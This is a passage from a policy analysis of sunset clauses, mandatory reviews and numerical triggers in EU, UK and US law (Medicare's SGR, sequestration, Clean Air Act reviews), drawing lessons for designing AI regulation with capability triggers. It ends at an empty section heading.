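Israel's 1999 ban on human cloning combined a five-year expiry date with monitoring of the technology. The bill proposed that a medical ethics committee follow genetic research, report to the health minister every year, and advise on whether to extend, change or repeal the law. The law was meant to remain temporary indefinitely, so that the Knesset would have to revisit it as the science developed. During a renewal debate in 2016, the chair of the Knesset's science committee said the expiry date had given members a chance to amend the law, and questioned how soon they would have done so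 if it had been permanent. An AI law could copy this structure but would need votes far more often than every five years.

The history of section 215 also suggests that a capability trigger might lack the pressure of a deadline. Snowden's disclosures gave Congress a strong reason to reconsider the law in 2013, but it changed the law only in 2015, when the old version expired. A model passing a dangerous-capability test would give legislators the same kind of reason, and they could ignore it just as easily. A drafter could add a deadline by making the rule expire a fixed time after the trigger fired, perhaps six months. But if legislators then failed to agree, the safety rule would disappear soon after AI had become more dangerous. For a law that restricts companies, it would be safer for a stricter rule to take effect at the deadline.

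## Counts and audits of mandatory reviews

Congress acted on time on eight of the ten dates when post-2001 surveillance powers were due to expire, partly because missing a date meant losing the powers. Missing a mandatory review has no such consequence, and people outside the agency may not notice. The EU, Britain and the United States all require such reviews, and auditors have checked some of them. Many of the reviews happen late and some never happen. There is much less evidence on how often a rule changes after a review.

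### Reviews of EU law

Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke (2024), in *Review clauses in EU legislation*, found a review clause in 178 of the 240 laws that the European Parliament and the Council adopted under the ordinary legislative procedure between January 2022 and September 2024. 150 of these laws called for a full review or evaluation, and the other 28 called for something lighter, such as a report on how the law was being applied.

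Emergency laws were an exception. Of 37 measures adopted in response to crises such as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, 28 had no review clause, although legislators had passed many of them without assessing their likely effects. An AI law rushed through after a serious accident could easily lack both an impact assessment and a review clause.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Scrutiny Toolbox* explains that Parliament's committees can use these lists to monitor the Commission. But Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke did not examine whether the Commission then did what the clauses required. The European Court of Auditors checked this in *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) for a sample of 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016, from the Commission departments for the environment, industry, home affairs and health. The totals below differ because not every question applied to every review.

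| What the auditors checked | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Review was late | 69 of 85 | 81% |
| Review stated a clear outcome or next steps | 79 of 88 | 90% |
| Parliament reacted within six months | 17 of 77 | 22% |
| Council reacted within six months | 27 of 77 | 35% |

The average delay was just over a year, and 16 months for the more thorough evaluations. Member states caused some of it by applying the law or sending their data late, and some reviews covered more than the law required. A 16-month delay may not matter much for a law on noise or waste, but if the compute used for the largest AI training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would rise more than eightfold in that time.

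Even when a review states next steps, the law may not change. None of the four departments routinely reported on what happened after its reviews. The auditors found that 27 of the 32 legislative initiatives in the Commission's 2017 work programme built on an earlier review, but this does not show that most reviews lead to proposals. If the Commission had completed 270 relevant reviews, for example, only one in ten would have led to a proposal.

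One of the auditors' examples resembles the problem with compute thresholds, because the indicator used in the law no longer tracked what the law was meant to limit. In November 2013 a Commission review acknowledged that the official emissions test for cars might not represent real driving, so cars could pass it and still exceed the legal limits on the road. The review came early enough to be useful, but the Commission's impact assessment for a new proposal on vehicle pollution, published two months later, took no account of this finding. The "Dieselgate" scandal over emissions cheating broke in September 2015.

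Many reviews also lack good evidence. Of the 80 completed reviews that the auditors checked for data limitations, two-thirds reported some, and 29 of 102 laws had no clause requiring member states to monitor how the law was working. The Commission's own quality-control board considers at most a third of evaluations good enough to inform the impact assessment for an amendment, according to *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), by the think tank Bruegel. Bruegel adds that officials hesitate to act even on good evaluations when that would reopen a law that took long and divisive negotiations to pass. The AI Act also took long and divisive negotiations to pass.

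The Commission's standard advice on timing would be hard to follow for AI laws. It recommends collecting data for three to four years before a first evaluation, and warns against evaluating a law more often than every five to eight years. Legislators already ignore this advice sometimes. In Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke's data, 40 of the 150 full review clauses require the first review after only two years. An early review of an AI law would have little data to use, but a review on the recommended schedule would describe models that developers had long since replaced.

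The EU also changes laws without waiting for a review. Bruegel counts eight packages of amendments that the Commission proposed in 2025 to simplify EU law, all without an impact assessment. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, three years before the Act's first general evaluation is due.

### Post-implementation reviews in Britain

British ministers are supposed to use post-implementation reviews to decide whether to keep, amend, repeal or replace a regulation, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025) explains. The committee is an official body that scrutinises the government's evidence for its regulations. Only a quarter of OECD countries, including Britain, formally require such reviews, according to the Social Market Foundation's *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (2023).

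The worst figures come from the environment department, Defra. A watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection, found that Defra had missed or been late with all 49 of the required reviews that were due, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*. Another seven were not yet due.

Public criticism seems to have helped. Defra published one review in 2022, 25 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2025) of a letter from the department's most senior official. Thérèse Coffey, then the environment secretary, had promised Parliament that the department would clear the backlog by the end of 2024. In May 2025, ten of the 43 reviews overdue in February 2024 were still outstanding, and the department promised to finish them by the end of 2025. It had also published four other reviews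 early.

It is harder to tell how careful these reviews were. The Regulatory Policy Committee had scrutinised only ten of the 64 that Defra published between the start of 2023 and early 2025, according to its *Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025). From all departments, the committee had received 30 reviews of existing rules since the start of 2021, compared with 140 assessments of new proposals.

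In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee published a league table of the departments furthest behind on their reviews, and eight departments promised to deal with their backlogs. The transport department missed its June 2025 deadline. In May 2026 it still had nine reviews outstanding and had given no date for finishing them, according to the committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). The business department missed two deadlines and had five reviews outstanding. It had almost cleared its old backlog, but four of the five had become overdue since the committee's previous update.

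### Ten-year reviews in the United States

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires American agencies to review a rule within ten years of issuing it if the rule has "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", meaning small businesses, local governments and other organisations. The agency has to consider, among other things, whether the rule is still needed, what complaints people have made about it and how much technology has changed. It can then keep, amend or repeal the rule.

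The law does not define "significant" or "substantial", so each agency largely decides which rules it will have to review. *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of regulation, points out that agencies have a reason to classify a rule as minor, since this spares them a later review. One recent edition of the government's regulatory agenda marked 219 of 2,551 active regulations, or just under 9%, as having a significant impact. Some agencies also hold that a rule they once classified as minor never needs a review, even if its effects turn out to be large.

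GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* gives an idea of how often agencies make that choice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, looked at rules from 2022 and 2023 at four agencies. The agencies had certified 55 proposed rules as having no significant impact on small entities and had carried out the full analysis for 20. These four issued 30% of the government's significant rules but 36% of its analyses, so other agencies probably analyse a smaller share. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Statement of Actions Letter dated 10/8/2025* (2025), agencies wrongly classified about two-thirds of significant rules as minor. That office represents small businesses within the government, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

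Agencies don't review all the rules that do affect small entities either. According to the American Action Forum, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has listed 388 completed actions affecting small entities since 1998, but has reviewed or begun to review only 46 rules since 1997. That is about 12%, but it isn't a true compliance rate because some of the 388 are less than ten years old and others may not meet the legal test.

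An agency that skips a section 610 review faces no penalty. Since 1996 the law has allowed people to challenge an agency in court over these reviews, but the forum searched for such a case and found none.

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely*, a rule meant to make the department comply with section 610. Most of the department's regulations would have expired unless officials assessed them every ten years and, where the law required it, reviewed them. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* describes a five-year transition period for older regulations. Opponents sued in March 2021, before the rule took effect, and HHS postponed the rule and later withdrew it (HHS, 2022). It would have been a direct test of whether officials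 are more likely to review regulations on time when a missed review makes them expire.

### Planned learning and everyday revision

McCray, Oye and Petersen wanted to know how often American agencies go beyond reviewing their rules on paper and adapt them to new knowledge. They started with a summary of what nearly 40 agencies had done after President George H. W. Bush ordered them in 1992 to examine all their rules within 90 days. The summary yielded only 11 candidates. Lawyers and officials suggested 12 more, and McCray and colleagues added nine government-wide initiatives, for a total of 32.

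More than half of the 32 programmes failed the first test, which was whether the programme had been carried out and had led to substantive changes. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept its promise. Under other programmes, agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence but left the rules alone. For example, the highway safety agency published a series of studies of what its old rules had achieved, but its staff knew of no rule adjusted as a result.

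Five of the 32 candidate programmes passed every test. They dealt with air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The candidates came from a summary and from people's suggestions, not from a full list of review duties, so this share is not a success rate for reviews in general. But the search was for successes, so finding only five suggests that they are uncommon.

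Aviation safety is the most useful of the five for AI, because an event starts the process instead of a date. When a civil aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board sends a team that it keeps ready. The board determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates aircraft. Congress separated the board from the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice. The board has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them. That is a far better record than that of any of the general review duties. However, many of the recommendations may have been small, and a crash is much easier to recognise than a new AI capability.

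*Dynamic Rulemaking* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Wagner and colleagues followed every rule in four regulatory programmes and found that agencies had revised most of them, generally without being prompted by a formal review duty.

| Programme | Original rules | Revised at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, toxic air pollutants | 81 | 67 | 83% |
| EPA, chemical testing | 21 | 21 | 100% |
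| Workplace safety agency (OSHA) | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Communications regulator (FCC) | 41 | 23 | 56% |

The two studies are compatible because they count different things. McCray and colleagues asked whether an agency had reopened a policy in light of evidence gathered for that purpose. *Dynamic Rulemaking* counts any published change to a rule's text, and many of the 462 revisions were trivial, such as OSHA's correction of a misprinted "of" to "or" in a table.

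Other small edits mattered more. OSHA changed a "should" to a "shall" in a rule on concrete construction and called it a technical correction, although the change apparently turned voluntary guidance into a legal requirement. The EPA exempted a group of industries from a standard on cleaning solvents without asking for public comment. Only about a third of all the revisions went through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft and must consider the public's objections.

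A regulator that can amend its own rules will probably update them even without a review clause. But many of these revisions are prompted by companies that have to comply with the rules. They will report a testing requirement that is impractical or too expensive, but they have less reason to report a threshold that has become too lenient. A scheduled review could catch that kind of error.

### Reviews missing from the counts

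Most of these figures have a problem with the denominator, which should be the number of reviews that were due. The European auditors sampled reviews that the Commission had carried out or at least begun, so their sample could not include reviews that nobody started.

Auditors who count only the reviews that were held overstate how often reviews happen on time and lead to changes. If 100 reviews fall due and officials hold 60, with 12 on time and 30 leading to a change in the rule, these auditors will report that 20% were on time and 50% led to a change. As shares of all the reviews due, the figures are 12% and 30%. Average delays are also too low if auditors leave out unfinished reviews, which tend to be the latest.

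A list of overdue reviews has the opposite bias because it leaves out reviews that officials completed on time. The UK government's *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2025* is better in this respect because it includes reviews that are not yet due, but its compilers warn that it may not be exhaustive. Under section 610, agencies can reduce the number of rules they must review by classifying more of them as minor.

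Capability triggers would make the problem worse. If a law requires a review once AI can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and no authority recognises that it can, officially no review is due and an auditor will find nothing to count. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to publish a yearly statement, with evidence, on whether the condition has been met. Auditors could then at least count the statements and check them against other tests.

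### What makes a review matter

No study here tests statistically which features make reviews succeed, but the cases suggest some. McCray and colleagues found that in all five of their programmes, those who assessed the evidence worked at some distance from those who decided on the rule. Where they could trace a programme's origin, the pressure to create it had come from outside the agency. Making an agency responsible for a review is therefore not enough, because an agency left to examine its own rule has little reason to hurry or find fault. Similarly, every overdue review in Britain had a responsible department, but Defra produced more reviews only when outsiders were counting them.

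A legal deadline does little by itself, as the European delays show, but it matters more if somebody is willing to sue over it. Environmental groups and others have sued over late reviews of American air-quality standards and won court orders for the reviews to proceed. Nobody seems to have sued over section 610 reviews, though courts can examine those too. This may be because a small business gains little from winning a review that may leave the rule unchanged. An AI law could name the groups entitled to sue over a missed review, but they would also need a reason to spend money on a lawsuit.

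The case for planning the evidence in advance is plausible but partly circular, since McCray and colleagues counted a programme as a success only if it gathered new evidence. The nutrition programmes are more persuasive because their funding changed while the task stayed the same. A panel of scientists reviewed the recommended daily amounts of nutrients about every five years while the National Institutes of Health paid its core costs. That funding ended in 1995, and the panel has since had to find sponsors for each review. A review of vitamin D and calcium in 2008 needed nine government agencies as sponsors, two of them Canadian. For AI, where useful tests can be expensive and go out of date within months, a review clause without a budget would probably produce a summary of what companies had already published.

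Finally, the clause has to oblige someone to answer the review. The Commission sends its reports to Parliament and the Council, which need not respond and mostly don't within six months. The White House budget office tried a stricter method in 2002. It selected 23 of the 71 American rules that members of the public had nominated for reconsideration, and the responsible agencies would have to defend those 23 in writing. The office had evidently dropped the exercise by 2004. California's SB 53 has the same weakness as the European reviews, because the Legislature does not have to vote on the recommendations it receives. A stronger clause would give the decision-maker a fixed period, say 90 days, to change the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it. A court could enforce that deadline without judging whether the threshold was right.

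## Numerical triggers in United States budget law

American budget law has long included clauses that depend on a number, as a capability trigger would. Congress first tied automatic spending cuts to deficit targets in 1985, and official analysts have tracked much of what followed. Many of the clauses concern Medicare, the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Congress has tried to restrain Medicare's costs with an automatic cut in fees, a warning that calls for a response, and a board with the power to make cuts itself.

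### The automatic cut in doctors' fees

In 1997 Congress adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR), a formula for the yearly change in the fees Medicare pays doctors. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* explains that officials compared everything Medicare had spent on doctors' services since April 1996 with a target. The target grew with doctors' fees, the number of patients, economic output per person and changes in the law. If spending matched the target, fees rose in line with the cost of running a practice. If spending exceeded the target, officials applied that increase and then cut the result by up to 7%. For example, if costs rose by 2% and the full 7% cut applied, fees would fall by about 5% (1.02 × 0.93 ≈ 0.95).

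Spending exceeded the target in 2002, and the formula then required cuts year after year. The first cut, of 4.8%, took effect. Congress overrode the rest with 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). The table shows selected years.

| Year | Change under the formula | Actual change |
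|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| 2003 | −4.4% | +1.4% |
| 2005 | −3.3% | +1.5% |
| 2007 | −5.0% | 0% |
| 2008 | −10.1% | +0.5% |
| 2010 | −21.3% | 0% until May, then +2.2% |
| 2012 | −27.4% | 0% |
| 2013 | −26.5% | 0% |
| 2014 | −20.1% | +0.5% |

The overrides made the cuts grow. From 2006, each law that blocked a cut also told officials to calculate the next one as if the override had never happened, so the missed cuts accumulated beyond the 7% limit. This made a short override look cheap, because official estimates assumed that fees would drop steeply as soon as it ended. In July 2012 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the ten-year cost of a one-year override at $18.5 billion and that of a ten-year freeze at $273 billion. Congress kept choosing short overrides. Two lasted only a month, and three times in 2010 one expired before Congress had passed the next.

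Slower spending growth then lowered the estimated cost of a ten-year freeze to $138 billion by February 2013. All three responsible committees passed repeal bills that year, and in April 2015, with a 21% cut about to take effect, Congress abolished the formula. Medical associations had made repeal a priority for more than a decade, according to *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015).

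The formula may still have held fees down somewhat. The fee increases that Congress allowed from 2003 to 2014 add up to only about 9%, and legislators could present even a freeze as a rescue. But Congress had wanted to limit total spending, and the number of services per patient kept growing. Doctors who ordered fewer tests got no reward, because the formula cut everybody's fees by the same percentage.

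### The Medicare funding warning

A 2003 law on Medicare is less strict. Each year the programme's trustees subtract its dedicated income, such as payroll taxes and premiums, from its total spending. General taxation has to cover the rest. If the trustees expect this remainder to exceed 45% of spending in the current year or any of the next six, they must report it. A second such report in a row is a "funding warning", and the President must then send Congress a bill in response. Congress must consider the bill on a faster timetable, but it does not have to pass anything.

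The trustees issued 16 warnings, one every year from 2007 to 2013 and from 2018 to 2026. By April 2022, after 11 of them, presidents had sent Congress one proposal and Congress had enacted no law in response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022). President George W. Bush sent the proposal in February 2008. That July the House of Representatives voted to suspend its fast timetable for considering such proposals for the rest of the session, and in January 2009 it suspended the timetable again for the next two years. Bush and Obama both held that the Constitution does not let Congress order a president to propose legislation.

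The clause worked as an alarm. In 2006 the trustees forecast that the ratio would pass 45% in 2012, and it did so in 2010. The warnings stopped for four years partly because the Affordable Care Act (President Obama's 2010 health reform) and other laws improved Medicare's finances, but Congress had not passed those laws in response to a warning. The latest Medicare Trustees report (2026) projects that the ratio will exceed 45% in the current fiscal year and requires the president to submit another proposal after the next budget.

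Critics reasonably complain that the indicator can improve without any reduction in Medicare's use of general tax revenue. Based on 2012 figures, when the ratio was 50.5%, Congress could have lowered it to 45% by raising $32.5 billion in payroll taxes, cutting hospital spending by $59 billion, or cutting spending on outpatient services by $108.2 billion. The first two would not have reduced the use of general tax revenue, because payroll taxes pay for most hospital care. The indicator can also worsen without any change in medical costs. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calculated in *Element of Medicare Trustees Report Could Spell Trouble for Beneficiaries* that abolishing one tax on pension benefits would have moved the date for passing 45% from 2012 to 2007.

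### The board that never met

The Affordable Care Act tried to take the decision away from legislators. It created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, made up of 15 experts whom the President would nominate and the Senate confirm. Each year from 2013, Medicare's chief actuary had to compare a five-year average of growth in spending per patient, partly based on forecasts, with a target. Until 2017 the target was the average of general and medical inflation. If spending grew faster than the target, the board had to propose savings, and the health secretary would carry them out unless Congress found the same amount elsewhere or ended the process. If the board proposed nothing, the secretary had to write the plan, so empty seats would not have prevented the cuts.

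The board's seats stayed empty because no president nominated anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) attributes this to the trigger never having fired. The actuary's yearly figures for 2017 give average growth of about 2.2%, below the target of about 2.9%. Earlier forecasts had put the first firing in 2017, but the new forecast put it in 2021.

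Congress abolished the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) in February 2018, after the House had suspended its special procedures for the board's proposals in 2013, 2015 and 2017. By then the board had "almost universal opposition from the healthcare and medical communities", according to AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018). The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Final Government Funding Bill Includes Several ASA Priorities* (2018) criticized the board's "unaccountable appointees" and cuts that would fall mostly on doctors, since hospitals were exempt until 2020. Before the Affordable Care Act passed, the CBO had estimated savings of only $15.5 billion over five years, about 0.4% of Medicare's spending. Opponents were probably more worried about what a board they couldn't influence might do later.

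### The cuts that took effect in 2013

Sequestration is the cancellation of money that Congress has already granted, usually by the same percentage across many programmes. In August 2011 Congress gave itself until 15 January 2012 to pass a law reducing deficits by $1.2 trillion, with sequestration as the penalty for failure. Congress passed no such law, and GAO's *March 1 Joint Committee Sequestration for Fiscal Year 2013* (2013) explains how the cuts were calculated. Officials took 18% off the $1.2 trillion to allow for lower interest payments and divided the rest by nine years, which gave $109.3 billion a year. For 2013 Congress lowered the amount by $24 billion, to $85.3 billion, half of it from defence.

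President Obama ordered the cuts on 1 March 2013, the day the law required, and GAO found the calculations correct. Most defence spending fell by 7.8%, most other affected spending by about 5%, and Medicare payments by 2%. More than 770,000 federal employees had to take one to seven days of unpaid leave, according to an official report quoted in the Center for Effective Government's *Sequestration Report Highlights Detriments of Budgeting by Crisis*. GAO's *2013 Sequestration* (2014) reported that local housing authorities helped about 41,000 fewer very poor households with their rent than the year before.

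In the American Taxpayer Relief Act of January 2013, Congress cancelled that year's 26.5% cut in doctors' fees but postponed sequestration by only two months. Legislators in both parties disliked both cuts. They agreed that fees should stay where they were, but they could not agree on what should replace the savings from sequestration. This fits Kamin's argument that a preset consequence has force mainly while legislators are divided. Once they reached a deal, they reversed much of the reductions, and four later laws raised the spending limits the 2011 Act had set for the following years. For 2018, defence got back $80 billion of the $97 billion it would otherwise have lost, and other programmes got back $63 billion of $90 billion, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018*.

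The 2% cut in Medicare payments has lasted much longer, although the losers include the doctors who defeated the SGR. Congress suspended it during the pandemic, from May 2020. Hospitals wanted further relief, but the full cut returned in July 2022, according to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2022), and Congress has extended it to 2032. The cut is small enough for providers to tolerate. Congress also relies on extending it to offset the cost of unrelated bills, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Sequestration Extended Through FY 2029 Under New Budget Law* (2019), so legislators have a reason to keep it. Organised losers therefore don't always get an override, but they did under the SGR, when the cut was large and nobody in Congress had a use for it.

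### Keeping a trigger from firing

Congress can sometimes avoid having to cancel a consequence by first changing the number that triggers it. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, the White House budget office keeps a running score of how much new tax and benefit laws add to deficits. A debit at the end of a session of Congress should lead to sequestration, but no sequestration has ever occurred under the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 whose effects Congress left off the score, wholly or partly, and five more that reset the balance to zero. Together they removed $17 trillion from the ten-year score, including $3.9 trillion from the American Taxpayer Relief Act.

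Congress also left some of the cost of overriding the SGR off the PAYGO scorecard, so that portion did not count toward triggering sequestration. The most recent scorecard reset, in November 2025, avoided a sequestration of up to $200 billion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*.

The condition for this trigger was never met in the official record. The earlier theoretical prediction that numerical triggers fire as written and legislators then override them is therefore only partly right. It describes the SGR well, but legislators abolished the payment board before it could act and have kept the pay-as-you-go trigger from firing for 15 years.

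### How far the comparison with AI goes

Official budget figures can be disputed. Lynch and Saturno (2026) report that the CBO and the staff of Congress's tax committee produced two estimates for the large tax and spending law of July 2025, one showing that it added $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years and another showing that it reduced them by $366 billion. The estimates used different baselines, which determined whether extending expiring tax cuts counted as a new cost. Officials also changed the SGR's indicator in 2010, when they stopped counting drugs that doctors administer. Under the new measure, spending had first passed its target in 2005, not 2002.

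Budget law requires a named official to publish a figure by a known date. The yearly statement proposed earlier for AI regulators would copy this requirement, but it would be harder to produce. Medicare's actuary works from the government's own payment records, while an AI regulator would have to rely on tests of a company's unreleased models. The budget record therefore probably overstates how reliably officials would recognize that a capability trigger had been met.

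The budget record may overstate how often AI revision clauses would be overridden, because a clause that only opens a review puts nobody's income at risk. The Medicare funding warning is the closest budget equivalent to such a clause. It has remained law for 23 years, while Congress abolished both the SGR and the payment board, so a mild consequence seems to help a trigger survive. But presidents and legislators have mostly ignored the warning.

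The 2% Medicare cut suggests a middle course, in which the trigger imposes a small burden that lasts until somebody acts. An AI clause could, for instance, require the largest developers to send the regulator test results every three months from the day the trigger fires until the review is complete. Companies would have less reason to fight this duty than a ban, and some reason to want the review finished. This is a guess based on one lasting example from one legislature.

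An AI trigger would also hurt different groups. If it tightened the rules, the costs would fall on a few large companies, which can organise at least as easily as doctors. Loosening the rules would put the added risk on the general public, most of whom would never hear that the trigger had fired. A clause that could move the rules in either direction might therefore take effect mostly when it loosened them.

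## Scheduled reviews and preset triggers in environmental law

Since 1977, the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air-quality standards every five years. Private citizens can sue the government if it misses a review, whereas nobody could take presidents to court for ignoring the Medicare funding warning. The Act therefore provides nearly fifty years of evidence on what a right to sue adds to a deadline.

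### How EPA reviews an air-quality standard

The standards limit how much of six common pollutants outdoor air may contain. By law, the main standard for each pollutant must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when setting it. EPA's *Overview of the Environmental Protection Agency’s Process* (2024) describes a review in roughly these steps:

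1. EPA asks the public for new research and publishes a plan with the questions it will examine and a timetable.
2. Staff assess the scientific literature, especially what has appeared since the last review.
3. If the new evidence supports it, staff estimate the risk to people under the current standard and under alternatives.
4. Staff set out the options for keeping or changing the standard.
5. EPA's head, the Administrator, publishes a proposed decision, takes public comments and then publishes a final one.

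A committee of seven outside advisers, including at least one physician and one state pollution official, comments on the drafts before the Administrator decides. If the decision differs from their advice in any important respect, the Administrator must explain why. The programme is one of five that McCray and colleagues counted as successes.

The table covers the reviews of ozone and particulate matter (soot and dust) that EPA completed up to 2020. The dates and outcomes come from EPA's *Review of the Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2020) and *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020). The first reviews were due by the end of 1980. Each later due date is five years after the previous review ended, which is how groups suing EPA have counted.

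| Standard | Due | Ended | Deadline lawsuit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Dec 1980 | Feb 1979 | None recorded | Loosened from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million (ppm) |
| Ozone | Feb 1984 | Mar 1993 | Yes | Kept |
| Ozone | Mar 1998 | Jul 1997 | None recorded | Tightened to 0.08 ppm, averaged over eight hours |
| Ozone | Jul 2002 | Mar 2008 | Yes | Tightened to 0.075 ppm |
| Ozone | Mar 2013 | Oct 2015 | Yes | Tightened to 0.070 ppm |
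| Ozone | Oct 2020 | Dec 2020 | None recorded | Kept |
| Particles | Dec 1980 | Jul 1987 | None recorded | Changed to count only particles small enough to inhale |
| Particles | Jul 1992 | Jul 1997 | Yes | Tightened, with the first limits on fine particles |
| Particles | Jul 2002 | Sep 2006 | Yes | Daily limit on fine particles cut from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Particles | Sep 2011 | Dec 2012 | Yes | Yearly limit on fine particles cut from 15 to 12 |
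| Particles | Dec 2017 | Dec 2020 | None recorded | Kept |

Nine of the 11 reviews were late, by about four years on average. The delays have shrunk, from more than six years for the reviews due in the early 1980s to three years or less for those due since 2011.

Lawsuits have prompted much of the review activity. The American Lung Association won a court order in 1994 for the particle review that ended in 1997, and a 2003 suit led to a consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce) covering the reviews that ended in 2006 and 2008. Legal Planet's *The long slow path to improved air quality standards* (2013) shows how quickly a suit can work. EPA had expected to finish a particle review by August 2011. Several states and the Lung Association sued in February 2012, a court ruled against EPA in June, and EPA issued the new standard in December. According to the Environmental Defense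 Fund's *Court asked to order deadline for action on overdue smog standards*, the groups that sued over the next ozone review saw legal action as a last resort but expected more delay without it.

Of the 11 reviews, eight changed the standard, including five of the six that followed a deadline suit. The suits may not have caused the changes, since groups that want cleaner air mostly sue when they expect a tighter standard. The evidence of harm has also grown most for ozone and fine particles. The most recent reviews of the other four pollutants all left the main health standard unchanged.

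The 2020 ozone review shows that an agency can hurry without a court order if its leaders want to. The Administrator ordered staff in 2018 to speed up, and EPA (2020) announced that it had met the five-year deadline for only the second time in the Act's history. The table lists the review as two months late, but it was exactly on time by the statute's calendar, which sets a deadline every five years from 31 December 1980. The particle review, finished the same month, followed the same fast schedule. EPA skipped a second draft of that review's science assessment, although its advisers had found the first not comprehensive enough. Six months later, under a new president, EPA reopened the particle decision.

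### Acting between scheduled reviews

Reopening the decision tested whether a regulator can update a standard early without repeating the whole procedure. EPA wrote a supplement to its 2019 science assessment, focusing on newer studies. The advisers, who had disagreed in 2020, now all agreed that the yearly limit of 12 micrograms was too high. In March 2024 EPA lowered the limit to 9.

Industry groups and a coalition of states sued. After the presidency changed again, EPA first said it would write a new rule, then asked the court in November 2025 to strike down the existing one, which would have let the agency avoid the procedure for changing a rule. EPA argued that even an early revision needed the "thorough review" that the law requires every five years (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

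On 26 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument. In its opinion, reprinted in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the court calls the five-year review "an action-forcing device" to keep standards from falling too far behind the science. EPA may revise a single standard sooner, based on the evidence most relevant to that standard, but it must still complete the next full review when it is due. For particles, that was December 2025, counting from the 2020 decision.

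In July a court in California gave EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that violate the new limit, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). In August business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026).

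The combination of a fixed date and a lighter procedure for early changes is worth copying in AI law, but EPA's version would be too slow because the early revision took two years and nine months from announcement to final rule.

### When nobody wants to sue

Citizens who can enforce a deadline won't do so if they don't want the review. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's April survey, lists overdue reviews of the air quality standards for five of the six pollutants. EPA last completed a review for carbon monoxide in 2011, lead in 2016, nitrogen oxides in 2018, sulphur dioxide in 2019 and ozone in 2020. No suits to force any of these reviews were pending, according to the survey, because environmental groups want to avoid an outcome they would dislike.

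Environmental groups sued over the late nitrogen oxides review and obtained a consent decree in 2024 that required a decision by November 2028. In July 2026, they agreed with EPA to move the deadline to 2029, after President Trump leaves office (Guillén 2026, *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump's successor*). A lawyer for one of the groups said "it was better to hope for a more favorable future administration".

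This makes sense because the old standard stays in force until EPA replaces it, so a group that fears a looser standard gains from delay. Companies that would welcome a looser standard could sue instead, but a company satisfied with the present standard gains little from a review that might tighten it.

Yeatman (2014), a critic of EPA, objects to the suits for a different reason. Congress has set the agency more deadlines than it has the resources to meet, so whoever sues helps decide which duties it performs first, and nearly all the plaintiffs are national environmental organisations. The objection is fair, since an AI regulator with ten overdue reviews and one lawsuit would probably start with the review in the lawsuit, even if another mattered more. But without suits, the agency's leaders would choose which reviews to do, and they might not do any of them.

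Some legislators have proposed less frequent reviews. The U.S. Congress' *Air Quality Standards Implementation Act of 2024* (2024), a House bill, would have changed the interval from five years to ten. In June 2025, a House subcommittee discussed another bill to lengthen it, according to Hill Heat's *Weakening the Clean Air Act National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2025). A longer interval would let more reviews meet the deadline but would not make them happen sooner.

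### Toxic air pollutants

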